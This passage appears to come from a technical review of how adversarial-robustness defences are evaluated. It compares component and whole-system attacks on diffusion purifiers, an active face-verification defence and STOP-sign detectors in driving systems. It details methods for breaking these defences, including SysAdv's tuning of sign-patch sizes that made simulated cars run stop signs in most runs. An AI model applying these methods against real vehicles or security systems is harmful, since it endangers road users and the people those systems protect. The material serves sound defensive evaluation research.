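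| EMPIR | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 | The vote |
| ME-Net, standard training | 35% at ε = 8/255 | 15% | The filter's true derivative |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Typically fooled by about 15 changed pixels | Nothing |

Only the first two rows support the claim about components. In the other four, the attacks were stronger because they used a better loss, averaged over the defence's randomness, or included a filter that the earlier attack had left out.

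### Where leaving a part out failed

The sparse Fourier defence compresses each image and rebuilds it before classification. Its designers attacked the classifier alone, passed the altered images through the defence, and found that most of the attacks no longer worked. But the defence is fully differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues could attack it and the classifier together. A standard attack then needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, almost exactly as many as for an undefended classifier.

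Mixup Inference gives a cleaner comparison, because the numbers come from one defended classifier under attacks that include more and more of the defence. At test time, this defence blends the input with several other images, classifies each blend and averages the results. An attacker unaware of the blending left accuracy at 63.4%. The designers' adaptive attack, which averaged perturbations from several PGD runs, left roughly 57%. Backpropagating through the blending reduced accuracy to 43.9%, only 1.4 percentage points above the 42.5% that the same network scored without the defence.

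Attacking the whole defence also worked better on ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. One attack in the original paper computed a perturbation for the reconstructed image and then applied it to the input. It did significantly worse than PGD with BPDA, which included the filter in the forward pass. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions, which reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. They also attacked the classifier without its filter and couldn't get accuracy below 10%. This didn't give them a better attack on the full defence, but it showed that there was little left to gain.

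In these cases, whether the attack succeeds depends on where the omitted stage sits. The generative classifier's detector comes after the VGG features, so an attacker who controls the features can ignore it. The filters in the Fourier, Mixup and ME-Net defences come before the classifier, so every perturbation must still work after passing through them. An attacker who targets one stage can therefore often leave out the stages after it, but usually needs to account for everything between the pixels and that stage.

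Finding the right stage to attack takes some judgement. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could do it comprehensively. As evidence, they cited AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set of automated attacks, which had been tried on four of the same thirteen defences and only partly succeeded on two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely. Five years later, two of the same researchers tested whether AI agents could do this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found that their best group of agents broke 87% of defences written as homework-style exercises and 37% of real ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 37% figure is probably out of date.

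### Purification by diffusion models

Diffusion purifiers seem like ideal targets for a component attack. They add noise to an image and then remove it in many small steps, each of which runs a large neural network, in the hope of removing the adversarial perturbation too. DiffPure, the best-known version, can take hundreds of steps, so the path from the classifier's output back to the pixels may contain thousands of layers.

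Memory is a serious obstacle to attacking the whole defence. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), for example, reports using up to 25 GB to track gradients through only five denoising steps. Memory limits led early evaluators to approximate the purifier or leave it out, and the accuracy they reported was far too high.

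BPDA's simplest stand-in assumes that a filter barely changes a clean image, which holds for blurring and JPEG compression. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that diffusion purifiers, unlike these filters, make strong, structured changes even to clean images. The stand-in therefore gives the wrong gradient for purifiers. Black-box attacks, the usual fallback, also did poorly. In *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023), two of them reduced DiffPure's accuracy only from 89% to about 83%.

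Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found a much better approximation. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they built a shorter version of the purifier and backpropagated through that. DiffPure's accuracy was 81.5% under BPDA and 46.8% under the new attack. The accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. Lee and Kim recommend backpropagating through the full defence when memory allows and through the shorter version otherwise.

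Kang and colleagues changed the objective as well. Their attack adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

L = L_cls + λ · L_dev

L_dev measures how far the images in the denoising chain have drifted from the noisy images at the matching steps during noising. The attacker uses it to try to disrupt the purifier at many points along the chain, without relying only on a signal from the classifier at the end. The attack is joint because part of its objective targets the purifier and part targets the final answer. Kang and colleagues used checkpointing to save memory. Their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%, compared with 70.6% under the attack its designers had used.

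*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) showed that the apparent evidence for targeting the purifier directly came from an unfair comparison, because the end-to-end attacks had used bad gradients. One fault was that rounding in a popular software library slightly changed the time values of the denoising steps, so programs that recomputed the chain could evaluate the network at different times in the backward pass than in the forward pass. At DiffPure's usual setting, the resulting error was as large as the gradient. For GDMP, which keeps comparing the image with the original input while it denoises, earlier code ignored the part of the gradient that runs through this comparison.

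The table gives one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using figures that Kassis and colleagues collected or measured. The evaluators purified each finished attack image once. The runs differ somewhat in their settings, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

| How the attack handled the purifier | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it and attacked only the classifier | – | 90.1% |
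| BPDA | – | 75.6% |
| Adjoint method, a numerical approximation | 70.6% | – |
| Earlier code for full gradients | 62.1% | – |
| Shorter purifier (Lee and Kim) | 48.3% | 24.5% |
| Extra loss on the purifier (Kang and colleagues) | 46.9% | – |
| Corrected full gradients (Kassis and colleagues) | 48.1% | 19.5% |

The attack on the classifier alone barely reduced GDMP's accuracy, which was 93.5% without any attack. With corrected gradients, the plain end-to-end attack used only ten optimisation steps but nearly matched the attack with the extra loss. *ADBM* (2024) offers some independent support, as it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.8% using full gradients and many random draws per step.

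Kassis and colleagues also reran the attack with the extra loss using their corrected gradients. They scored it by majority vote, where the system purifies each image several times and gives the most common answer. On DiffPure, accuracy was 39.45% with or without the extra loss. On GDMP, the extra loss lowered accuracy by a further 2.35 percentage points, or six of the 256 test images. On ImageNet, it weakened the attack, leaving 42.2% accuracy compared with 32.8% for the plain attack. So the advantage of targeting the purifier mostly disappeared once the whole-system search worked properly.

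An evaluator might have noticed the problem earlier by comparing two attacks on DiffPure. When an image counted as broken if any of ten purifications failed, BPDA, which only roughly approximates the gradient, left DiffPure with 32.8% accuracy, while an earlier program meant to compute the full gradient left 36.9%. An attack using exact gradients should be at least as strong as one using approximate gradients. With the corrected code, the full-gradient attack left 17.2%.

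The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported accuracy under attack was above 92%, but the original attack had no meaningful gradient to follow, because the gradient along the guidance path requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. With those derivatives included and a majority vote over 128 purifications, accuracy was about 26%.

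Kassis and colleagues also argue that even an end-to-end attack on such a system exploits the purifier. Their proof rewrites the gradient so that the classifier's output for each possible purified image stays fixed, and the attack changes only how likely the purifier is to produce that image. The same rewriting works for any sufficiently smooth random filter, so it doesn't prove that the purifier is weaker than the classifier. But it suggests why an attacker with accurate gradients may not need to choose which component to target.

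Attacking through a learned imitation of the purifier was less successful than computing the purifier's own gradient. *Keep It Real*, a 2025 study of compression-based purifiers, trained a separate network to imitate a diffusion purifier and attacked through that network. This took about 2,000 GPU-hours and failed, probably because the imitation didn't reproduce how much the purifier's outputs vary from run to run. The study then attacked a purifier with only nine steps, few enough to compute exact gradients. The attack took two days on two graphics cards and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. This second purifier was weaker, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

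That variation provides much of the protection. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes an attack in which the attacker knows the purifier's random draws in advance. The paper concludes that these purifiers rely on randomness to avoid the most effective attack directions, and do little to remove the perturbation itself.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that averaging the gradient over all of the purifier's random draws can mislead the search, so they concentrated on the draws where the purifier is vulnerable. In their experiments, this selective attack was clearly stronger than the full-gradient attack. But with the corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues found that it gained only three images out of 256 on DiffPure and was considerably weaker than the full-gradient attack on GDMP.

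Even with correct gradients, an attack with a strict limit on each pixel left DiffPure with about 39% accuracy under majority voting. Kassis and colleagues then replaced the pixel limit with a limit on perceived difference and spread smooth changes over many neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise is less likely to remove. Accuracy under majority voting fell to about 3% or lower in every combination they tested. This attack still runs through the whole pipeline, but it uses a different set of perturbations, so its success is not evidence about whether the earlier search missed effective perturbations within the pixel limit.

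Newer purifiers may hold up better. *TARO* (2026) repeats the smooth attack and reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard purifiers but substantially higher accuracy for its own method. Defenders have also begun to consider evaluation when designing defences. *NADD* (2026) uses a purifier with 38 steps, few enough to compute full gradients during testing.

### Taking the worst result for each input

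No single attack was best in every case. Matching VGG features evaded the detector when a direct attack on its statistic failed, while attacking only the classifier was nearly useless against GDMP. Evaluators can't know beforehand which kind of system they are testing, so it is sensible to run several attacks and count an input as broken if any of them succeeds.

Let cᵢₐ be 1 if the system still handles input i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. With n inputs, robust accuracy is

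(1/n) · Σᵢ minₐ cᵢₐ

The minimum over attacks belongs inside the sum, so that an image counts as correct only if it is classified correctly under every attack. Many papers instead compute an accuracy for each attack and report the lowest, which is always equal or higher. Suppose an end-to-end attack breaks images 1 to 50 out of 100, and a component attack breaks images 51 to 90. The lowest accuracy for a single attack is 50%, but an attacker who tried both on every image would reduce accuracy to 10%.

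Reporting only the strongest single attack can understate the error rate by almost 100 percentage points, according to *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which introduced a way to combine attacks in a software library by counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it. For example, if each of 100 attacks breaks a different image in a set of 100, accuracy is 99% under each attack but zero under all of them combined. In practice, the strongest attack often comes very close to the combined result, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The difference should matter most when the attacks fail for different reasons, as component and end-to-end attacks often do.

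The same rule applies to repeated runs of one attack. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the error-correcting code by targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and counted a success at any step of any run. With these 45 runs per image counted this way, accuracy fell from just under 20% to under 5%.

When a defence is random, its measured accuracy depends on how repeated runs are scored. Suppose a perturbation fools the system in 15% of purifications. If the attacker can submit it ten times, the chance of at least one success is about 80%, but the perturbation would hardly ever win a majority vote among ten. This is why the same full-gradient attack left DiffPure with 17.2% accuracy when one success was enough and 39.5% under majority vote. The first figure is appropriate when an attacker can keep resubmitting until one attempt succeeds, as with a spam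 filter. The second describes a different defence, which takes more computation because it purifies each input several times and takes a vote.

Randomness can also make a list of attacks look stronger than it is. The generative classifier misclassified unmodified handwritten digits in 5% to 10% of attempts, so an evaluator who ran enough useless attacks would eventually record a "success" for nearly every image. To avoid this, the evaluator can use one set of random draws to choose the most damaging perturbation for each input, then measure how often that perturbation works on fresh draws.

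## Embodied Active Defense: perception, policy and whole-system attacks compared

Unlike the classifiers in the previous section, Embodied Active Defense (EAD) has a policy, which turns a camera and so determines the perception model's next input. Wu and colleagues made their claim about components while testing EAD. They attacked the perception model, the policy and the whole system on the same task, with patches of the same size. This is a very direct test of the claim, although a small one.

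### A camera that takes a second look

EAD's main task is face verification, or deciding whether two pictures show the same person. A neural network turns each picture into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers. The system then compares the two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and treats a similarity above about 0.24 as a match.

The attacker wears glasses with an adversarial pattern that covers 8% of the image. A dodging attack aims to stop the system from recognising the wearer, while an impersonation attack aims to make it match the wearer to a specific other person. Without a defence, the better attacks succeed on nearly every pair of faces.

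EAD looks at the face from up to four angles. After each view, a transformer (a type of network that processes sequences) combines the new embedding with the earlier ones. The system uses the result to update its embedding of the face and to decide how far to rotate the camera next. A patch that works from one angle then has to keep working as other views come in. The camera can turn only about 20 degrees to either side and 14 degrees up or down. According to *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, limits like these prevent the system from succeeding simply by moving to an angle that hides the patch.

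Wu and colleagues trained EAD on faces covered with patches of random noise, so its training included no real attacks. Training the policy by gradient descent required a differentiable simulation, so they rebuilt photographs of celebrities as 3D faces with EG3D, a generative model that can render a face from different angles. All the face results come from this simulation.

The learned movements contribute a lot to the defence. One experiment tested EAD against 3DAdv, an existing attack that averages over viewpoints so that its patch works from many angles. When EAD was trained without patches, 3DAdv achieved impersonation in 30.8% of cases with random camera movement and 11.3% with the learned policy. Adding the noise patches to the training lowered the second figure to 7.2%. The policy therefore looks like a worthwhile target, because an attacker who disabled it might regain much of the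 lost success rate.

The successor, REIN-EAD, takes up to 16 views. EAD's policy chooses each movement for what the next view alone will add, and it often returns to angles it has already tried. REIN-EAD learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The reward at step t is

rₜ = L(ŷₜ₋₁, y) − γ · L(ŷₜ, y)

where L is the prediction loss, ŷₜ is the prediction after view t, and γ = 0.95. A view that lowers the loss earns a positive reward. When the rewards for H steps are added up with weights γᵗ⁻¹, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving L(ŷ₀, y) − γᴴ · L(ŷ_H, y). The policy can't influence the loss at the start, so maximising the total reward amounts to minimising the loss at the end.

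This training needs no gradient through the camera's movement, so it also works in simulators that can't supply one. REIN-EAD also replaces the noise patches with patches optimised in advance against the face-recognition network. Neither system loses accuracy on unpatched faces. The undefended network scores 88.9%, EAD 90.5% and REIN-EAD 89.0%.

### Four searches for the same pair of glasses

All four adaptive attacks build on 3DAdv and use its settings. They search over the inputs of a model that generates the patch, taking 150 steps and averaging over ten samples at each step. They differ in their objectives and in which parts of the system they compute gradients through.

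The whole-trajectory attack maximises the loss on the final prediction and uses the full gradient. A patch p affects that prediction in two ways, because it appears in every view oᵢ and also influences the camera angle sᵢ from which the system takes each later view. By the chain rule,

dL/dp = Σᵢ (∂L/∂oᵢ)(∂oᵢ/∂p) + Σᵢ (∂L/∂oᵢ)(∂oᵢ/∂sᵢ)(dsᵢ/dp)

The left sum is the patch's direct effect on the pictures, and the right sum is its effect through the camera's movements. Computing the right sum requires differentiating through the policy and the renderer. The attack would otherwise have taken nearly 90 GB of memory for four views, but Wu and colleagues used checkpointing to fit it onto a single consumer graphics card.

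The surrogate-policy attack has the same objective but replaces the policy with random rotations, drawn uniformly from the permitted range. These angles don't depend on the patch, so the sum on the right disappears. Hanselmann and colleagues dropped the same kind of term when they searched for traffic that would make a self-driving car crash.

The perception attack also uses the random camera, but it maximises the squared change that the patch causes in b_τ, the belief after the last view.

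The policy attack is supposed to hold the camera still, so that the system keeps seeing the face from the angle where the patch works. In slightly simplified notation, the published objective is to maximise

L(ȳ, y) + c · ‖π(b)‖²

where ȳ is the final prediction, π(b) is the rotation that the policy chooses, and c = 100. This formula rewards movement, because the second term grows as the camera turns further. An attack that holds the camera still would need a minus sign, but both papers print a plus.

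The sign matters a great deal at c = 100, because a turn of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) changes the second term by 4, while a loss based on cosine similarity can change by at most 2. The sign may be a misprint. The README for the code released with *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* lists five attacks for evaluation, none of them adaptive, so it doesn't show which sign the experiments used. If they used the plus sign, the results are for an attack that makes the camera move more.

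Only the perception attack is strictly a component attack. The policy attack combines the final prediction with the policy's output, so it is closer to a joint attack.

### The results, counted in faces

The table shows the success rates alongside those of 3DAdv and a transfer attack, which computes its patch on a different face-recognition network. The researchers started with 100 pairs of faces for each task. The counts in brackets are inferred from the percentages, which fit totals of slightly under 100 pairs, presumably because the researchers left out pairs that the system already got wrong.

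| Attack | EAD, dodging | EAD, impersonation | REIN-EAD, dodging | REIN-EAD, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate policy | 22.11% (21/95) | 8.33% (8/96) | 8.16% (8/98) | 4.21% (4/95) |
| Perception | 10.11% (9/89) | 1.04% (1/96) | 3.06% (3/98) | 2.11% (2/95) |
| Policy | 16.84% (16/95) | 9.38% (9/96) | 2.06% (2/97) | 2.17% (2/92) |
| Whole trajectory | 15.79% (15/95) | 7.29% (7/96) | – | – |
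| 3DAdv, not adaptive | 13.68% (13/95) | 7.21% (7/97) | 13.54% (13/96) | 7.37% (7/95) |
| Transfer, not adaptive | 7.36% (7/95) | 5.20% (5/96) | 7.29% (7/96) | 2.08% (2/96) |

Against EAD, the policy attack succeeded on one more pair of faces than the whole-trajectory attack in dodging, and on two more in impersonation. Rerunning either attack with a different random seed could easily change the result by that much, so these numbers can't show that the policy is the better target.

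The surrogate-policy attack leads the whole-trajectory attack by six pairs in dodging and by one in impersonation. If both attacks ran on the same faces, the likelihood that the dodging lead arose by chance depends on how many pairs only one of them broke. If the surrogate-policy attack broke all 15 pairs that the whole-trajectory attack broke, plus six more, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If it broke seven pairs that the other attack missed and missed one that the other attack broke, the figure would be about 7%. The published results don't include the outcome for each pair.

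If the surrogate-policy attack's lead is real, it supports skipping the policy when computing gradients, as Hanselmann and colleagues' result did. It doesn't support moving the objective to an earlier stage, because the attack still targets the final prediction.

The perception attack tests that more cleanly, because it shares the random camera and optimiser settings with the surrogate-policy attack and differs only in its objective. Moving the objective from the final prediction to the belief cut successes on EAD from 21 to 9 in dodging and from 8 to 1 in impersonation. The perception attack, the only true component attack of the four, did worst on EAD. On both tasks it also did worse than 3DAdv, which took no account of the defence.

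This may be because impersonation, unlike the other task, requires an embedding close to that of one particular person. The perception attack only pushes the belief away from its clean value, in almost any direction. In 512 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.05 of zero, far below the threshold of 0.24, so the attack would match the right person mostly by luck.

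Dodging only requires the embedding to move away from the wearer's own, so a large change in belief should help. But it might not be enough if much of the change is in directions the final comparison ignores, like the variable u in the toy example.

A better component attack would aim at a particular belief. Tramèr and colleagues broke the generative classifier by matching the features of a chosen picture. An attacker here could similarly minimise the distance between b_τ and the belief that the other person's face produces. None of the four attacks does this, so their results are evidence against one crude objective but don't settle whether the perception model is a good target.

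Wu and colleagues also report no component-level measures of success, such as how far the perception attack moved the belief or how often the policy attack kept the camera still. The perception attack may have failed to corrupt the belief, or it may have corrupted it without changing the decision. These would be different weaknesses in the attack, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

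### Why the full gradient may have done worse

Wu and colleagues suggest that vanishing or exploding gradients limited the whole-trajectory attack, and that averaging over random camera movements may have reduced the problem. This is plausible, but they report no gradient sizes.

Four views is also a short chain. In the simulator, each new angle is the old angle plus the rotation, sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ, so the derivative of one angle with respect to the one before is

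dsₜ₊₁/dsₜ = I + daₜ/dsₜ

The identity matrix I carries the influence of earlier angles forward undiminished unless the policy's response cancels it, so gradients are less likely to vanish along this path. They could still explode if the policy reacts sharply to small changes in the image, which could multiply the gradient many times over in three movements.

Using a random camera may have been a better way to train the patch. The surrogate-policy attack trains it on views of the face from across the permitted range, which favors a pattern that works from many angles. The whole-trajectory attack uses only the angles that the policy currently chooses. If a small change to the patch sends the camera elsewhere, the progress made at the old angles may be lost, even if the gradients are perfectly accurate.

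An evaluator could distinguish these explanations with little extra work by recording the gradient's size at each view, or by starting the whole-trajectory attack from the finished surrogate-policy patch. If the full gradient improves that patch further, it is useful, and the original search probably got stuck.

### Signs that REIN-EAD has a worse worst case

REIN-EAD has no whole-trajectory result because the 16-view attack didn't fit in memory, even with checkpointing. The obstacle looks practical. If the attack stored a checkpoint after every view and recomputed the rest, its peak memory should grow only slightly with the number of views, although it would take longer. The research group also had larger machines, since it had trained EAD on eight A100 data-centre graphics cards.

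The adaptive attacks that did run on REIN-EAD are hard to trust, because 3DAdv beat all of them. It broke 13 pairs in dodging and 7 in impersonation, while the best adaptive attack broke 8 and 4. 3DAdv apparently targets only the face-recognition network, not the policy or the part that combines the views. The adaptive attacks search over the same kind of patch, so they evidently missed one at least as good as 3DAdv's. Starting each adaptive search from the 3DAdv patch and keeping the best result would have guaranteed a dodging rate of at least 13.54%.

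The same thing happened with three earlier versions of REIN-EAD, which differed in the patches they saw during training. In impersonation, 3DAdv had success rates of 12.8%, 13.2% and 7.4% on these versions, while the adaptive attack had 6.4%, 5.1% and 4.2%. On three versions of EAD, the adaptive attack had matched or beaten 3DAdv, with 31.1% against 30.8%, 15.6% against 11.3%, and 8.3% against 7.2%. One likely reason it lost this advantage on REIN-EAD is that it kept its old settings, so ten samples per step now had to represent random paths of 16 views instead of four.

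In dodging, the transfer attack broke seven of REIN-EAD's pairs without using the target network's weights, while the perception and policy attacks, which had full access, broke three and two respectively. This is another warning sign, one that Athalye and colleagues described, and it suggests that the searches with full access went wrong.

This matters for the claim that REIN-EAD improves on EAD. Under the surrogate-policy attack, the dodging rate fell from 22.11% for EAD to 8.16% for REIN-EAD. But with patches covering 12% of the image, 3DAdv succeeded in about a third of dodging attempts on both systems, and its impersonation attempts succeeded more often on REIN-EAD (15.8%) than on EAD (10.4%). At least part of the apparent gain may therefore come from a weaker search. Still, both systems resist attack much better than the competing defences. Under adaptive attack, the best of the filters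 and retrained networks that Wu and colleagues tested for comparison had a dodging rate of 65.2%, against 22.1% for EAD.

Mistakes in the published tables are a further reason not to rely on differences of one or two pairs. One table for EAD swaps the two 3DAdv rates, putting the higher one under impersonation. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, a comparison of reward designs appears to shift REIN-EAD's results by one column, so the adaptive rate of 4.21% is where the 3DAdv rate of 7.37% should be. The main table also gives a "worst-case" dodging rate of 14.43%, which doesn't match the rate for any attack the paper lists.

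Wu and colleagues give the surrogate-policy rate as EAD's main adaptive result, although their policy attack did slightly better in impersonation. The later paper defines EAD's worst-case rates as the highest achieved by any single attack. It would be more informative to count the pairs broken by at least one attack. For dodging on EAD, the four adaptive attacks broke 21, 9, 16 and 15 pairs, so together they broke between 21 and 61. The researchers could work out the exact number without new experiments.

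### Objects and vehicles

A larger experiment with REIN-EAD used scanned 3D objects in 176 categories. The camera could swing up to 90 degrees to either side and rise to directly overhead. The patch covered 20% of the object's bounding box as seen from the front. The renderer supplied gradients for the object's surface but not for the camera's movement, so ordinary backpropagation through the whole trajectory was impossible. The experiment's only adaptive attack was the one using the surrogate policy, chosen because it had worked best on faces.

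The adaptive attack succeeded in 28.96% of cases, while none of the six non-adaptive attacks exceeded 4.34%. Without a patch, REIN-EAD correctly classified 88.93% of the 1,192 test objects, or about 1,060. The adaptive attack therefore succeeded on about 307 of these objects and each non-adaptive attack on at most about 46, a difference far too large to be chance.

The best non-adaptive attack, MeshAdv, also averaged over the camera's full range of angles, so the extra successes probably came from including the part of the perception model that combines the views. Including the filters strengthened the attacks in the previous section in a similar way.

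In the face experiments, by contrast, including more of REIN-EAD had made the attack weaker than 3DAdv. The number of samples could explain the difference. MeshAdv averaged over 128 samples per step, compared with ten for the attacks on faces. If the surrogate-policy attack on objects also used 128, it had a much better chance of finding a patch that stays effective over a long series of views. Rerunning the face attack with more samples would test this. Even so, 28.96% was the lowest adaptive success rate of any defence in the experiment, and the next lowest was 45.08%.

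REIN-EAD also defends vehicle detection in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the camera moves around a parked car with a patch on its side. One of the attacks, SIB, is a joint attack that devotes half of its objective to hiding the car from the detector and half to disturbing the features that enter REIN-EAD's view-combining module. SIB lowered average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 83.15% to 81.97%, while an attack aimed only at the detector's output lowered it to 82.82%. On the undefended detector, both attacks lowered the score from about 81% to below 29%.

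A difference of less than one point is weak evidence about whether the extra target helped. The experiment also included no attack that accounted for the camera's policy. Because the surrogate-policy attack changed the results for objects so much, the vehicle scores are best read as results against attackers who don't know about the defence.

One reported failure hardly depends on gradients. A patch covered the face of a green doll, and REIN-EAD kept classifying the doll as broccoli in successive views. Moving the camera can't help much if the patch hides the feature that identifies the object. The attacks on objects always put the patch at the centre of the bounding box, so an attacker who could also choose the patch's position might do considerably better.

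The group that built the defences ran all of these evaluations, and most of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their developers' own tests. An outside team could attack EAD and REIN-EAD without rebuilding them, because the repository for *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* provides trained models and the evaluation faces.

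## STOP-sign attacks: fooling the detector without changing the drive

A car approaching a STOP sign sees it from many views, like the moving camera in Embodied Active Defense, and later stages of the driving system can combine those views. Attacks that hide the sign usually target the object detector, the model that draws a labelled box around each object in the image. Researchers have mostly scored these attacks by the share of frames in which the detector fails. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether such attacks also make a complete driving system run the sign.

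### Five attacks and no violations

The researchers chose three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, which all put a patch on the sign. None had public code, so the team rebuilt RP₂ and FTE from the papers and got sign images for SIB from its developers. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP₂ succeeded in 61.0% of frames, close to the published 63.5%, so errors in rebuilding the attack probably don't explain the later results.

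They printed the signs at full size, stood them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 m away down to 4 m. They then ran the video through three versions of YOLO, a fast detector popular for real-time use, and through the slower Faster R-CNN. This gave a detection rate for each of nine distance bands.

The researchers simulated the driving in SVL, which provides the sign's true position. They randomly dropped enough of these true detections to match the detection rates measured on the road. The rest of the system was a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and standard controllers for speed and steering. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting.

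| Attack and detector | Frames missed, ordinary sign | Frames missed, attacked sign | STOP-sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLO v2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0% |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 44.5% | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 44.5% | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0% |

The figures for attacked signs are the paper's component-level success rates. The figures for ordinary signs are derived from its detection rates by distance, averaged in the same way, and they make the attacks look much weaker. YOLO v2 never detects an ordinary sign from more than 20 m away, and five of the nine distance bands lie beyond 20 m. RP₂'s 71.2% is therefore less than five percentage points above the detector's miss rate without an attack.

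Ten runs without a violation in one setting are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26% in that setting. The paper counts only settings in which the car reliably stops for an ordinary sign, and its later results leave out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. The finding of no violations therefore seems to be based on about 110 attacked runs, rather than the 150 that the design implies.

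### Braking distance and the tracker's memory

A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 6 m/s², the hardest braking in the study, this distance is about 10 m from 25 mph, 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. Hiding the sign at closer range doesn't help the attacker because the car has already started to brake, nor does hiding it only at long range, because the car can still notice the sign in time.

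The tracker sits between the detector and the planner and links boxes from successive frames into a track for each object. It starts a track only after H detections in a row, which filters out brief false alarms, and deletes one only after R misses in a row, which bridges brief gaps. Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, while one research tracker uses H = 4 and R = 40. Controllers and location rules can also override a model, but the researchers attributed the car's safe stops in this experiment to the tracker, which always had a track of the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

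Suppose an attack makes the detector miss the sign in each frame independently with probability 0.7. The probability of six misses in a row is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, so a tracker that drops the sign after six misses will sometimes lose it. The probability of twenty in a row is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An attack can therefore hide the sign from the detector in most frames but almost never remove it from a tracker that drops it only after twenty misses.

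Real misses are correlated, because consecutive frames look nearly the same. If a patch worked throughout 70% of approaches and never in the others, the detector would miss 70% of frames and the car would run the stop sign 70% of the time. The simulator dropped detections independently within each distance band, so its results may understate the danger of the original attacks.

Distance affected detection even more than chance did. The table shows how often YOLO v5 detected an ordinary sign, a sign with the original FTE patch, and a sign with the improved patch the researchers designed next.

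| Distance | Ordinary sign | Original FTE | FTE with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |

At 35 mph, the last chance to notice the sign comes just before the 20 m mark. With the original patch, the detector still finds the sign there in 88.2% of frames, so the probability of four detections in a row is about 0.6, and a track soon forms. Beyond 30 m the attack worked well, but it mattered much less there.

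A car that brakes more gently has to detect the sign from farther away. At 3.4 m/s², a car doing 35 mph needs about 36 m to stop, and at that distance the detector hardly ever detects the patched sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that, in these conditions, violations occurred in 20% to 50% of runs with the original FTE attack, depending on the tracker's settings, compared with none under hard braking. The comparison includes no runs with an ordinary sign, which YOLO v5 also often fails to detect at 36 m, so the patch may not have caused all of these violations.

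Simpler vehicles have no tracker to compensate for errors. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked small robot cars in which a basic controller converts a network's output into steering. PGD changed the steering substantially, but the attack ran on the car's own computer and lowered its frame rate, which may have contributed to the change.

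### SysAdv: the same target at more useful distances

The improved attack, SysAdv, is still designed to make the detector miss the sign. It differs from the original attacks only in the sign sizes used to optimise the patch. The original attacks used EOT with sizes drawn uniformly from a wide range.

A real approach doesn't produce uniform sizes. For a camera with focal length f, a sign of width L at distance D has an apparent size of s = fL/D. If a car starts at distance D₀, drives at a constant speed v and records η frames per second, the number of frames before the sign reaches size s is

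F(s) = (D₀ − fL/s) · η/v

The number of frames at each size s is the derivative, ηfL/(v·s²), so SysAdv draws s with probability proportional to 1/s². A sign should appear about 40 pixels wide four times as often as 80 pixels wide, because its image grows slowly while the car is far away.

SysAdv also limits the range of sign sizes to those seen between the braking distance and roughly the distance at which the detector first detects an ordinary sign. A narrower range makes the optimisation easier. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained RP₂ on signs 30 to 100 pixels wide, it succeeded in 70.5% of simulated frames. Training on signs 30 to 416 pixels wide reduced this to 51.9%, and the patch had no effect between 10 and 15 m.

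The next table gives the share of ten runs in which the car ran the sign.

| Attack, detector and speed | Original | New size distribution only | New range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLO v2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
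| FTE, YOLO v5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives the gain as "around 70%", which has to mean percentage points because the violation rate started at zero in every setting. With both changes, the average rate is 71.7%. It would be 70.0% without an extra smoothing term, which the researchers added only for YOLO v5 at 25 mph after the standard version had failed in all ten runs.

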